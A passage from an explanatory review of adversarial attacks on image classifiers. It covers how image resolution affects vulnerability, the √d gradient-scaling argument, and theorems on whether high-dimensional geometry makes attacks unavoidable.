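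Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared the most robust network at each image size. As size increased from 64 to 400 pixels, MSE₉₀ fell about 6-fold on Food-30 and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. Because MSE is a squared quantity, the typical change per pixel value fell by less, about 2.4-fold on Food-30 and 4.7-fold on ResynthDB. MSE also declined at success rates other than 90%.

The most robust network sometimes changed with image size, which affects the size of the drop. On Food-30, it was the adversarially trained ResNet-50 at every size. On VegSeed, it was an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. The drop between these best networks was 15-fold, but the drop for ResNet-50 alone was only 5.6-fold. On ResynthDB, the most robust network changed from an adversarially trained MobileNet to CLIP with JPEG compression, and the drop for a fixed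 network and defence ranges from 6-fold to more than 300-fold.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that ResynthDB shows the largest effect because its classifiers rely on weaker cues. This is plausible because the ten generators worked from the same 100 text prompts, so the subject of a picture gives little help and the network must look for subtle traces of how the generator works. Shrinking an image may remove the finest traces. At 400 pixels, a network may learn to use them, and an attacker could then alter them with a tiny change.

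More detail also made the networks more accurate on unaltered images. The high-resolution networks could therefore still be more accurate overall at very small distortions, and they lost this advantage only as the attack grew stronger.

### The same results in L2

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report distortion as MSE. Multiplying it by d and taking the square root gives the L2 norm. A 64×64 colour image has a d of 12,288, so an MSE of 0.000316 corresponds to an L2 norm of √(0.000316 × 12,288) = 1.97. At 400×400, d is 480,000, and an MSE of 0.0000568 corresponds to an L2 norm of 5.22. The L2 values in the next table were calculated this way, and the researchers did not publish them.

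| Network | Measure at 90% attack success | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, Food-30 | MSE, in millionths | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| | L2 | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| MobileNet, undefended, Food-30 | MSE, in millionths | 12.5 | 3.01 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| | L2 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, undefended, ResynthDB | MSE, in millionths | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
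| | L2 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The MSE falls sharply in all three cases, but the L2 distance rises in the first, barely changes in the second and falls in the third. Larger images are therefore easier to attack for all three networks when measured by MSE, but for only one when measured by L2.

From 64 to 400 pixels, d grows 39-fold, so the L2 distance rises if the MSE falls by a factor of less than 39 and drops if it falls by more. By this rule, the L2 distance rises for 28 of the 36 combinations of convolutional network, defence and dataset, drops for seven and barely changes for one. The eight combinations without an increase are all MobileNet or ResNet-50 networks on ResynthDB. EfficientNet's L2 distance rose even on that dataset, so the type of network matters as well as the task.

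MSE measures how much the attacker changes a typical pixel value, which is closer to what a viewer might notice, while L2 measures how far the attacker moves the whole image through the space of possible images. Many theoretical results use L2.

A rise in the L2 change needed to fool the networks doesn't mean that they became more robust in any useful sense, because the L2 distance between pictures also grows, in proportion to their side length. When two pictures grow from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the distance between them grows about 6.25-fold. The change needed to fool the adversarially trained ResNet-50 grew only 2.65-fold. Relative to the distance between pictures, it shrank by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 5.3 for the undefended MobileNet.

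All three networks in the table thus fall short of the standard of comparison at 400 pixels. A classifier that first averaged the large food photographs down to 64×64 and then used the 64-pixel ResNet-50 should withstand an MSE close to 316 millionths, against 56.8 millionths for the network trained on the large images. This estimate is approximate because the researchers shrank their images by interpolation, not by averaging. The classifier would lose some accuracy on clean images, but someone willing to accept that could avoid the loss of robustness per pixel.

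### Forcing a particular wrong label

The attacks described so far succeed if the network gives any wrong label, but a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "macarons" for a picture of pizza. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues repeated their tests with each class in turn as the target. They left out images that belonged to the target class or that the network had assigned to it before the attack.

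Targeted attacks also needed a smaller MSE on larger images, both on average over all targets and for the most difficult target. The table shows the MSE needed for a targeted attack divided by the MSE needed for an untargeted one, again at 90% success and for the most robust network at each size.

| Dataset | Average target, 64 px | Average target, 400 px | Hardest target, 64 px | Hardest target, 400 px |
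|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.82 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | 3.56 | 2.63 | 5.46 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | 3.46 | 3.90 | 6.46 | 6.48 |

For an average target, an attack that chooses the label thus needs a few times the MSE of one that accepts any wrong label, or about 1.5 to 2 times the L2 distance. The MSE ratio falls as image size increases on VegSeed and Food-30. On ResynthDB it drops to 2.27 at 128 pixels and then rises again, which the researchers attribute to numerical fluctuations in extremely small distortions. Using different networks at different sizes may also contribute.

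They also stress that the difference between the targeted and untargeted MSE shrinks as images grow. It does so on all three datasets, but the difference doesn't always shrink when the values are converted to L2. On Food-30 the difference in MSE falls from 805 to 92 millionths, while the difference in L2 rises from 1.7 to 3.2. The L2 difference also rises on ResynthDB, from 0.8 to 1.2, but falls on VegSeed, from 2.7 to 2.3. The ratio between the two is a better guide, because converting from MSE to L2 only replaces it with its square root. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that this ratio approaches 1 for very large images, but the proof relies on an assumption about how images are distributed that their own measurements call into question.

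### How far the measurements can be trusted

Like the distances that DeepFool finds, every MSE₉₀ is only an upper bound on the change an attacker needs. Nobody has shown that the attack overestimates the true minimum by the same proportion at every size, so differences in MSE₉₀ between sizes may partly reflect the attack. The adversarially trained EfficientNet on VegSeed is a possible example. Its MSE₉₀ falls almost 10-fold between 64 and 128 pixels, from 667 to 68 millionths, and then only about 3-fold between 128 and 400 pixels. The 64-pixel network may really be that robust, or its gradients may have led the attack to larger changes than necessary. A different kind of attack could help to tell which.

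An adaptive attack also has to account for the two defences that alter the input. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which gives an attacker no useful gradient, so the attack has to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation. An attack on the noise-removing network has to compute gradients through that network as well. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not state whether their attack did either. If it didn't, their figures for these defences are too high.

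The trends for undefended and adversarially trained networks do not depend on this, and neither do the headline results for Food-30 and VegSeed, which come from adversarially trained networks. The ResynthDB result does, because the best network at 400 pixels used JPEG compression. Without the two input defences, the best MSE₉₀ on ResynthDB would fall about 48-fold instead of just over 20-fold.

CLIP resizes every input to 224×224, so the network always receives the same number of pixel values, whether the picture started at 64 or 400 pixels. The published description does not say whether the attacker changed the image before or after resizing. If it was after, d was 150,528 in every case and the L2 conversion for the other networks does not apply. The count of 36 combinations therefore leaves CLIP out. CLIP's MSE₉₀ on Food-30 still fell 6.5-fold without a defence. The number of inputs to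 the network can't explain that drop, so the extra detail in the pictures, or the attacker's ability to add finer patterns, must play a part.

The three convolutional networks were pretrained on ImageNet, normally with images of about 224 pixels, so they may have been better suited to some sizes than others from the start. The researchers trained only one network for each combination, so the figures include any variation between training runs. VegSeed has about 450 test images, and its MSE₉₀ depends on the 45 or so that are hardest to attack.

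Some of the changes are also so small that saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round many of them away. For the undefended MobileNet on 400-pixel food photographs, the typical change is about 0.17/255 per pixel value, or a sixth of one 8-bit step. For the undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, it is about 0.06/255. The measurements therefore apply to an attacker who can feed unrounded pixel values into the network, and they probably overstate how easily someone could fool it by uploading a picture.

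### Other tests at high resolution

Haldar and colleagues resized photographs from two ImageNet classes, dogs and churches, to 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. At each size they trained ResNet-18 with 30 different random starts, and average accuracy was 99%. They then attacked the models using PGD at L∞ budgets of up to 16/255. Robust accuracy was lower at higher resolution, so the trend also appears in L∞ and does not depend on a single training run.

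The equal accuracy means that the smaller images had enough detail for the task. Haldar and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension at each size. One of their methods gave 20.9 at 64 pixels and 22.8 at 320, although d rose 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200, so the extra pixels seem to have added very few new ways for the pictures to differ. But dogs and churches are easy to tell apart, and a task that needs fine detail could show a sweet spot like the one on CIFAR-100.

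*Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares two systems that answer questions about images or describe them. Both use the same language model, but one connects it to a version of CLIP with 224-pixel inputs and the other to a version with 336-pixel inputs. On COCO, a collection of photographs with captions, the two systems scored 116 and 119 without an attack. After a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, the 224-pixel system scored 90 and the 336-pixel system scored 19.

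Part of that gap may come from the attack. APGD, a refined version of PGD that normally does more damage, left the 336-pixel system with a score of 30, so at least one of the attacks was much weaker than it could have been. The two CLIP versions were also prepared separately and may differ in more than resolution. At a budget of 16/255, the smaller input no longer had a consistent advantage, and the better resolution depended on the task.

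## How gradients grow with the number of pixels

Networks trained on enlarged pictures often fail after a smaller change per pixel than networks trained on the originals, even though enlarging a picture doesn't change the task. One explanation is that this comes from the classifier, whose output depends on every pixel value. An attacker who changes more values by the same small amount can therefore have a larger total effect. The size of the increase depends on the network's weights, the parameters that multiply its inputs.

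### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simplest version of this argument in 2014. A linear classifier multiplies each of the d pixel values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. An attacker can raise every pixel value with a positive weight by ε and lower every one with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε · m · d,

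where m is the average absolute weight. The L∞ norm of this change is ε however many pixels there are, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to d if m stays the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect with logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. A model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST misclassified 1.6% of unaltered images and 99% of images after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, since their usual components behave almost linearly, which makes the networks easier to train.

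### Why the growth is √d

The weak point of the argument is the assumption that m stays the same as images grow. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected it. They started from the loss L of any classifier with a gradient. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ ∇ₓL · δ,

which ignores any curvature in the loss. If the attacker's budget is ε in the Lp norm, the largest possible value of the right-hand side is

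ε · ‖∇ₓL‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm. For an L∞ attack, q is 1, so the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, as in FGSM. For an L2 attack, q is 2, and the best change points along the gradient.

If the d gradient values have a typical size g, an L∞ attack raises the loss by about ε·d·g. This increase stays constant for larger images only if g shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

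In an untrained network, g shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d. People choose the size of the random initial weights so that signals neither explode nor fade as they pass through the layers. Suppose a neuron has d inputs of typical size 1, and its weights are independent and random with mean 0 and variance v. Its output has variance d·v, so v must be 1/d to keep the output at a typical size of 1. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, and the attacker's gain is about ε · d · 1/√d = ε√d.

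Enlarging a CIFAR image from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies d by 64 and √d by 8. The table shows the effect on a single neuron when ε is 0.01 and the weights are normally distributed with an average absolute value of about 0.8/√d.

| | 32×32 | 256×256 |
|---|---|---|
| d | 3,072 | 196,608 |
| √d | 55 | 443 |
| Average absolute weight | 0.0144 | 0.0018 |
| Change in output, best L∞ attack | 0.44 | 3.5 |
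| Typical change in output, random signs | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The output has a typical size of 1 in both cases, so the effect of the same change per pixel goes from moderate to overwhelming. If m had stayed fixed, the effect would have grown 64-fold instead of eightfold. The last row is for noise that moves each pixel value up or down by ε at random. Most of the noise's contributions to the output cancel, whereas the attacker chooses the signs so that they all add up.

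The choice of norm matters here too. The L2 norm of this neuron's gradient is about √(d · 1/d) = 1 at any image size, so a change with a given L2 norm has the same effect on a large image as on a small one. The √d growth returns in L2 only if the budget grows along with the image, as it must to allow the same change per pixel:

| Attack | Relevant gradient norm | How that norm grows | How the budget grows for a fixed change per pixel | Growth of the attacker's gain |
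|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1 | √d | Constant | √d |
| L2 | L2 | Constant | √d | √d |
| L1 | L∞ | 1/√d | d | √d |

The undefended MobileNet on food photographs roughly fits this pattern, because the L2 change needed to fool it hardly varied between 64 and 400 pixels.

### Deep networks before training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same rule for deep networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. The proof makes these assumptions:

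- Each neuron after the input has a ReLU, and the ReLUs switch off half of their inputs, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path from input to output passes through the same layer twice.
- The weights have mean 0 and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. The 2 makes up for the half of the signal that the ReLUs remove.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights leaving the same neuron are uncorrelated.

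The assumptions about weights hold by design under He initialisation, a standard way of choosing their starting values. The assumption about ReLUs is an approximation. Under these assumptions, an attack that changes each pixel by a fixed amount raises the loss in proportion to √d in any fully connected network. The result extends to convolutional networks if every pixel has equivalent paths to the output, which is nearly true except at the edges of the image.

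The proof works by counting paths. The gradient of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all active paths between them, and each path contributes the product of its weights. A network with two hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ neurons has n₁·n₂ such paths. The average squared contribution of one path is (1/d)·(1/n₁)·(1/n₂), because each layer supplies a weight variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs and a one-half chance that the ReLU is active. The cross terms between different paths average to zero, so the mean squared gradient is

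n₁·n₂ · 1/(d·n₁·n₂) = 1/d.

The layer sizes cancel, and the same happens with more layers. Changing the depth or width of the network therefore doesn't help.

Starting with much smaller weights would reduce the gradients, but it would also make the signal fade, so a deep network could not be trained. The theorem does not cover residual networks, whose shortcuts add a layer's input to its output. These shortcuts have fixed weights and break the assumption about variance, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the principle to hold for these networks too.

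A steep loss also does not necessarily mean that a decision boundary is nearby, because multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the loss and its gradient without changing any predicted label. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect fragile classifiers, but only experiments can show whether trained classifiers follow the rule.

### Training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks at each size with varying amounts of adversarial training. All the networks had the same number of parameters. An ordinary filter covers a smaller part of an enlarged image, so the researchers spaced out the points each filter samples to keep the coverage the same.

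After ordinary training, the average L1 norm of the gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability to PGD rose with it. The rule derived for random weights therefore also held for trained networks. Clean accuracy did not improve as the gradients grew.

Adversarial training made the growth slower, and enough of it removed the dependence on size. The same approximation explains why. Training on equal parts clean and attacked images amounts to adding a penalty to the loss:

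L(x) + (ε/2) · ‖∇ₓL‖_q.

For L∞ attacks, the penalty applies to the L1 norm of the gradient, which grows with √d. In a separate test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, networks trained with this penalty had almost the same accuracy and vulnerability as adversarially trained ones. Vulnerability also closely followed the average gradient norm, whichever of these methods the researchers used. On the enlarged images, accuracy hardly fell until the dependence on image size had nearly disappeared.

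The attacks in the enlargement experiment had a budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255. A linear approximation works best for such small changes, and the experiment doesn't show that adversarial training would also remove the effect of size at ordinary budgets. In the 2026 resolution measurements, adversarially trained networks did lose robustness per pixel on larger food photographs.

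As training went on, the gradients on training images shrank and stopped depending on image size, even without adversarial training, but those on test images rose and still scaled with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks fall back towards their initial behaviour away from their training examples.

The network's confidence may explain part of that difference. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is small when the network gives the true label a probability close to 1, as it does for most training images by the end of training. A test image that the network confidently mislabels can have a large gradient. The average test gradient therefore depends on both the network's sensitivity to pixels and its overconfidence.

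The training curves fit this interpretation. At 256 pixels without strong adversarial training, the loss on test images began to rise after 40 to 50 passes through the training data, while accuracy kept improving. Vulnerability rose with the loss. Stopping when the test loss was lowest gave a more robust but slightly less accurate network.

### The averaging solution and why training misses it

When images are enlarged by copying each pixel into a b×b block, a classifier can average each block and then apply a small-image network. The classifier then has the same L∞ robustness as that network and b times its L2 robustness.

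In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved the L2 result and its converse. Any classifier for the large images can be turned into a classifier for the small ones by first copying the small image's pixels to make a large image. Copying multiplies the L2 norm of a change to the small image by b, because each squared difference now occurs b² times. The small-image classifier therefore withstands changes of norm ε if the large-image classifier withstands changes of norm bε.

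The best achievable robustness is therefore the same at both sizes when the L2 budget grows by a factor of b. Size alone cannot lower it, but the distribution of the images may limit it.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this prediction on networks trained on MNIST digits of 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side. With adversarial training, the L2 change that the networks withstood doubled whenever the side length did, as predicted. Without adversarial training, the networks for larger digits were much easier to fool, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to a weakness in the training process.

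Those undefended networks did worse than the √d rule implies. The rule predicts that the L2 change needed to fool a network stays the same as images grow, but these networks failed after smaller L2 changes on larger images. The experiment's design may have contributed, because Shafahi and colleagues altered only the fully connected layer to fit each image size, so the filters covered a smaller part of each larger digit.

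A single fully connected neuron illustrates why ordinary training misses the averaging solution. Suppose b is 2 and the weights on the four copies of a pixel are 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. In an unaltered image the copies share one value v, so together they add 0.6v to the output. Four equal weights of 0.15 would add the same amount. But an L∞ attacker can change each copy separately by up to ε, and can therefore add ε(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 1.0ε to the output when the weights are uneven, compared with only 0.6ε when they are equal.

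Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each of a neuron's weights in proportion to the corresponding input. The four inputs are equal, so all four weights change by the same amount at every step. Training can change their sum, but the differences between them stay at their random starting values. With b² copies, these differences make the attacker's gain about b times as large on average as it would be with equal weights. The √d rule gives the same factor, because multiplying the side length by b also multiplies √d by b.

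Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, would gradually shrink the differences between the weights. The sum is 0.30 for the uneven weights in the example and 0.09 for the equal ones. This calculation is not exact for convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across the image. The more general problem is that ordinary training measures the loss only on unaltered images, where both sets of weights perform equally well. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that deep networks can represent functions that resist attack, but that training has to include robustness as a goal.

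Averaging can also be part of the network's design. An average-pooling layer replaces each group of k values with their average, so its weights are fixed at 1/k, whereas a neuron with random weights on k inputs has typical weights of 1/√k. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that pooling layers that average over a₁, a₂, …, aₙ values reduce the initial gradients by a factor of √(a₁·a₂·…·aₙ). If average-pooling layers alone reduced an image to one value per channel, the attacker's gain from an L∞ attack would no longer grow with d.

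Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks of each design. Networks with average pooling were more robust than those with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a group, or strided layers, which skip positions. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for all three. But the benefit was smaller than the theory predicts, because training increased the gradients of the average-pooling networks about tenfold. The researchers could not explain this increase.

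### Full-size photographs against shrunken ones

The averaging argument sets a minimum for what a classifier of large images can achieve, but real detail might help it do better. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 broader ones and collected about 80,000 photographs at 256×256 pixels. They trained networks on these photographs and on shrunken versions.

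Vulnerability rose with image size, much as it had on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images. But adversarial training achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so shrinking every picture before classifying it would have lost some of that performance.

This is direct evidence that higher resolution can help a defended classifier, but it comes from one dataset with 12 broad classes, and the attack budget was again very small. Finer classes could make the extra detail more useful, but they could also lead networks to rely on faint patterns that an attacker can easily alter.

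### Random noise and adversarial noise

The √d factor also describes how much larger random noise must be than an attacker's change to alter the label of a single image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the two in the L2 norm. When the decision boundary is flat, an attacker's shortest path to it is at right angles. A random direction in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length pointing that way, so random noise must be about √d times as long to reach the boundary. For a 224×224 colour image, √d is about 388.

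Between these extremes, an attacker may have to work within m randomly chosen directions but can pick the best combination of them. The smallest successful change then has a length of about

r · √(d/m).

When m is 1% of d, this is only ten times the unrestricted distance, which may still be too small to see. Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this with a perturbation made of faint, overlapping copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Their d/m was about 228, so the formula gives a perturbation about 15 times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. The perturbed image fooled the network but looked the same as the original.

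For curved boundaries, the proof requires the curvature to be small compared with m/(d·r). Fawzi and colleagues could not easily measure curvature in so many dimensions, but they tested the formula on LeNet with MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on two convolutional networks with ImageNet. They averaged over 1,000 images for each network and varied m from d down to d/100. The measured distances were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted distances. Individual results varied more on MNIST, where d/100 is only about eight directions.

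When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network and 17.9% for an adversarially trained one. Random noise almost never resembles the change an attacker would choose, so training on it does little to make a network resistant to attack.

The gap between random and adversarial noise is a difference between two changes to the same image, so it does not by itself show that larger images are easier to attack. Combined with the √d rule, it implies that networks for larger images should tolerate about as much random noise per pixel as networks for smaller ones, but less adversarial noise. Networks for the two sizes can therefore do equally well in a test with random noise even if the one for larger images is much easier to attack.

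### Attacks on only some of the pixels

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, extended this work to other norms. They confined PGD to a random set of pixel values or random directions, and measured how often it succeeded at different budgets. For every norm Lp with p above 1, the success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity,

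ε · (m/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For L∞ attacks this is ε·m/d, and for L2 attacks it is ε·√(m/d). An attacker who can reach fewer pixel values can therefore compensate with a larger budget:

| Share of pixel values the attacker can change | L∞ budget needed for the same success | L2 budget needed for the same success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ε | ε |
| 25% | 4ε | 2ε |
| 10% | 10ε | 3.2ε |
| 1% | 100ε | 10ε |

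A linear classifier gives the same formula. If the attacker can change a random tenth of the pixel values, the absolute weights on those values add up to about a tenth of the total, so an L∞ attack has about a tenth of the effect of an attack on all of them. For an L2 attack, the squared weights add up to about a tenth of their total, so the effect falls to √0.1, or about 32%. The formula was less accurate for L1 attacks, where the effect depends mostly on the largest weight the attacker can reach.

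In making these measurements, Godfrey and colleagues found that PGD never reached the edge of the budget with some common step sizes, so the real limit was smaller than ε. They adjusted the step size to the budget and, for L∞ attacks, to the number of available dimensions. Without this correction, the attacks would have seemed weaker than they were for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

Godfrey and colleagues suggest that confining an attack to m dimensions is effectively the same as attacking a classifier whose images have only m dimensions. This is true only if the weights stay the same, as they did in their experiments, which used a fixed classifier and varied how many pixel values the attack could change. The effect of an L∞ attack therefore grew in proportion to m, as in the original linear argument. A network built for more pixels starts with smaller weights, which reduces the growth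 from d to √d.

### Residual networks and transformers

Godfrey and colleagues tested networks including ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. Both are residual networks, a type the √d theorem does not cover, so the close fit is evidence that almost linear behaviour also explains attacks on this type. The fit does not test the theorem's prediction about image size, because each network worked at a single resolution.

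In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the image resolution and found that robustness per pixel fell as resolution rose, for both residual and other convolutional networks. They measured the size of successful attacks, not the gradients, and they leave open whether the architecture or the geometry of the data is the main cause of the drop.

The path-counting proof treats the weights as fixed random numbers, so it does not apply to transformers, which combine parts of an image using weights that depend on the image itself. Transformers may still follow the √d rule, but showing this would require a separate proof or measurements of their gradients at several image sizes.

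## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes attacks unavoidable

The √d rule applies to particular kinds of network. Other researchers have tried to prove that the geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes every classifier vulnerable on large images, whatever its design or training. Their proofs are valid, but they assume that the images of a class spread widely through the space of possible pixel values, and real images don't.

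### Most of a cube lies close to any half of it

Suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. For an image with d pixel values, the L2 distance to the decision boundary is √d times the difference between the average and 0.5. In an image of random noise, with every value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, that difference is typically about 0.29/√d. The √d factors cancel, so the typical distance is about 0.29 at any image size, and about 95% of noise images lie within 0.57 of the boundary. By comparison, two random noise images are about 23 apart at CIFAR size and 158 apart at ImageNet size.

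No other way of dividing the cube in half does much better. If a set fills at least half of the cube [0,1]^d, the share of the cube within L2 distance ε of that set is at least

Φ(√(2π) · ε),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For ε = 1 this is 99.4%, whatever the value of d. Mathematicians call the effect concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the volume lies close to any set that fills half of it.

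Shafahi and colleagues derive the formula from a known result about normally distributed points. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that, among sets of equal probability, half-spaces (the regions on one side of a flat boundary) grow least when we add every point within distance ε. A half-space with probability 1/2 grows to Φ(ε). Applying Φ to every coordinate turns a normally distributed point into an evenly distributed point in the cube. The slope of Φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), so this step shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. A change of ε in the cube therefore reaches at least as far as a change of √(2π)·ε in the original space.

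### Errors on two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applied a similar argument to an artificial task. A network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet PGD restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on that sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the same sphere was 1.25 apart.

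They proved that if a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d.

With d = 500, an error rate of 1% limits the distance to 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in 10 million raises this limit only to 0.23, so even a small gain in robustness requires a far lower error rate.

The distance to the nearest error shrinks as 1/√d because the sphere's radius is fixed at 1. When pixel values keep their usual range, an image's L2 length grows with √d. If the sphere is scaled to match, this distance stays constant in L2 and falls as 1/d in MSE.

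The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, and a perfect classifier for this task exists. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose hidden units square their inputs, and with unlimited training data it learned a boundary with no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another near-perfect classifier for the two spheres, which needs a modest number of training points and also resists attack. A boundary at radius 1.15 would withstand every change smaller than 0.15, so geometry alone doesn't make classifiers vulnerable to such changes here.

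### A theorem for images in a cube

Shafahi and colleagues proved a result that covers even classifiers without errors. It depends on the density of a class, meaning its probability per unit of volume. A class that spreads evenly over the whole cube has a density of 1 everywhere, and one that spreads evenly over a region of volume V has a density of 1/V there. Let U be the highest density of the class, and suppose that the classifier gives the label of this class to no more than half of the cube. For a random image of the class, the probability that the classifier mislabels it, or that some change with an L2 norm of at most ε alters its label, is at least

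1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The theorem as published has exp(−2πε²). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify this as a misprint and take the correct form from the proof.)

Points with other labels fill at least half of the cube, so all of the cube except a volume of exp(−πε²)/(2πε) lies within ε of them. Only images in that remaining volume are safe. The density never exceeds U, so the probability that an image falls there is at most U times the volume.

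The formula doesn't contain d. Image size enters when we express the budget per pixel, using ε² = d·MSE:

1 − U · exp(−π·d·MSE) / (2π√(d·MSE)).

If U and the MSE stay fixed as images grow, the subtracted term shrinks exponentially. The next table shows the result for U = 1 (random noise) when the attacker's budget equals a change of 1/255 in every pixel value.

| d | Equivalent L2 budget | Guaranteed share of vulnerable images |
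|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.11 | No information (below 0) |
| 3,072 | 0.22 | 37% |
| 12,288 | 0.43 | 80% |
| 150,528 | 1.52 | 99.99% |

The same formula holds for L∞ budgets but is much less useful there. At the usual CIFAR budget of 8/255, it gives a value below zero even when U is 1. A better proof could not help much, because a classifier that compares a single pixel with 0.5 withstands L∞ changes of 8/255 on about 94% of noise images, whatever the image size.

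The theorem also counts any change of label as a success for the attacker. If the true classes lie close together, a small change may turn an image into a real example of another class, and the new label is then correct.

### Enlarged digits and image complexity

Vulnerability grows with the number of pixels, d, if the maximum density of the image distribution, U, stays fixed. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, d rose up to 16-fold, but U rose too, because the pixels in each copied block always match. They concluded that the two effects cancel. Strictly, the theorem applies only with a little noise added to each pixel, because exact copies occupy no volume and have infinite density.

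The adversarially trained networks matched this prediction and also lost accuracy abruptly once the attack passed a certain size, as the exponential in the theorem would suggest. Shafahi and colleagues therefore suspected that the networks were close to the best possible robustness for MNIST. The abrupt loss is weak evidence for that because, as Gilmer and colleagues note, adversarially trained networks tend to fail just beyond the attack size used in training.

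Shafahi and colleagues then compared the 56×56 digits with CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes and has almost the same dimension (3,072, against 3,136 for the digits). The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool in L2, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to image complexity. Neighbouring pixels are less alike in CIFAR-10 than in an enlarged digit, and images within a class vary in more ways, so each class spreads over more of the cube and has a lower U. They think the differences between datasets depend more on complexity than on d.

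The comparison rules out d as the cause of this gap. But nobody measured U for either dataset, and the two also differ in contrast. Later progress on CIFAR-10 suggests that much of the gap in 2018 may have come from the classifiers rather than a fundamental limit.

### Counting every possible image

In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) count pictures, which avoids assumptions about density. They consider every possible picture of n×n pixels with a fixed number of bits per pixel value. They prove that if a classifier gives a label to at most half of these pictures, an attacker can get nearly every picture with that label classified differently by altering a number of pixel values proportional to n, although each picture has n² pixels.

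The table applies their formulas to colour images. Fewer than 1% of images with such a label can withstand every change of the size shown.

| Picture | Pixel values changed | L2 norm, 1 bit per value | L2 norm, 8 bits | L2 norm, unlimited bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 92 of 3,072 (3.0%) | 9.6 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 224×224 | 633 of 150,528 (0.4%) | 25.2 | 6.3 | 3.3 |

On larger images, an attacker has to change more pixel values, but a smaller share of them. The limit on L2 robustness grows with image size when the bit depth is low, but stops growing when the bit depth is unlimited.

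The classifier that separates bright from dark images shows why bit depth matters. To change its label on a typical noise image, an attacker must shift the sum of the image's d pixel values by an amount proportional to √d. With one bit, every value is 0 or 1, so the attacker has to flip about √d of them, which gives an L2 norm of about d^(1/4). With finer steps, the attacker can move all d values by about 1/√d each, which keeps the L2 norm constant at any image size. Dai and Gifford prove that, for a fixed bit depth, no classifier beats this one by more than a constant factor.

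Bit depth here means the pixel values the attacker may use. An attacker on MNIST can use every shade of grey, even though the digits are almost black and white.

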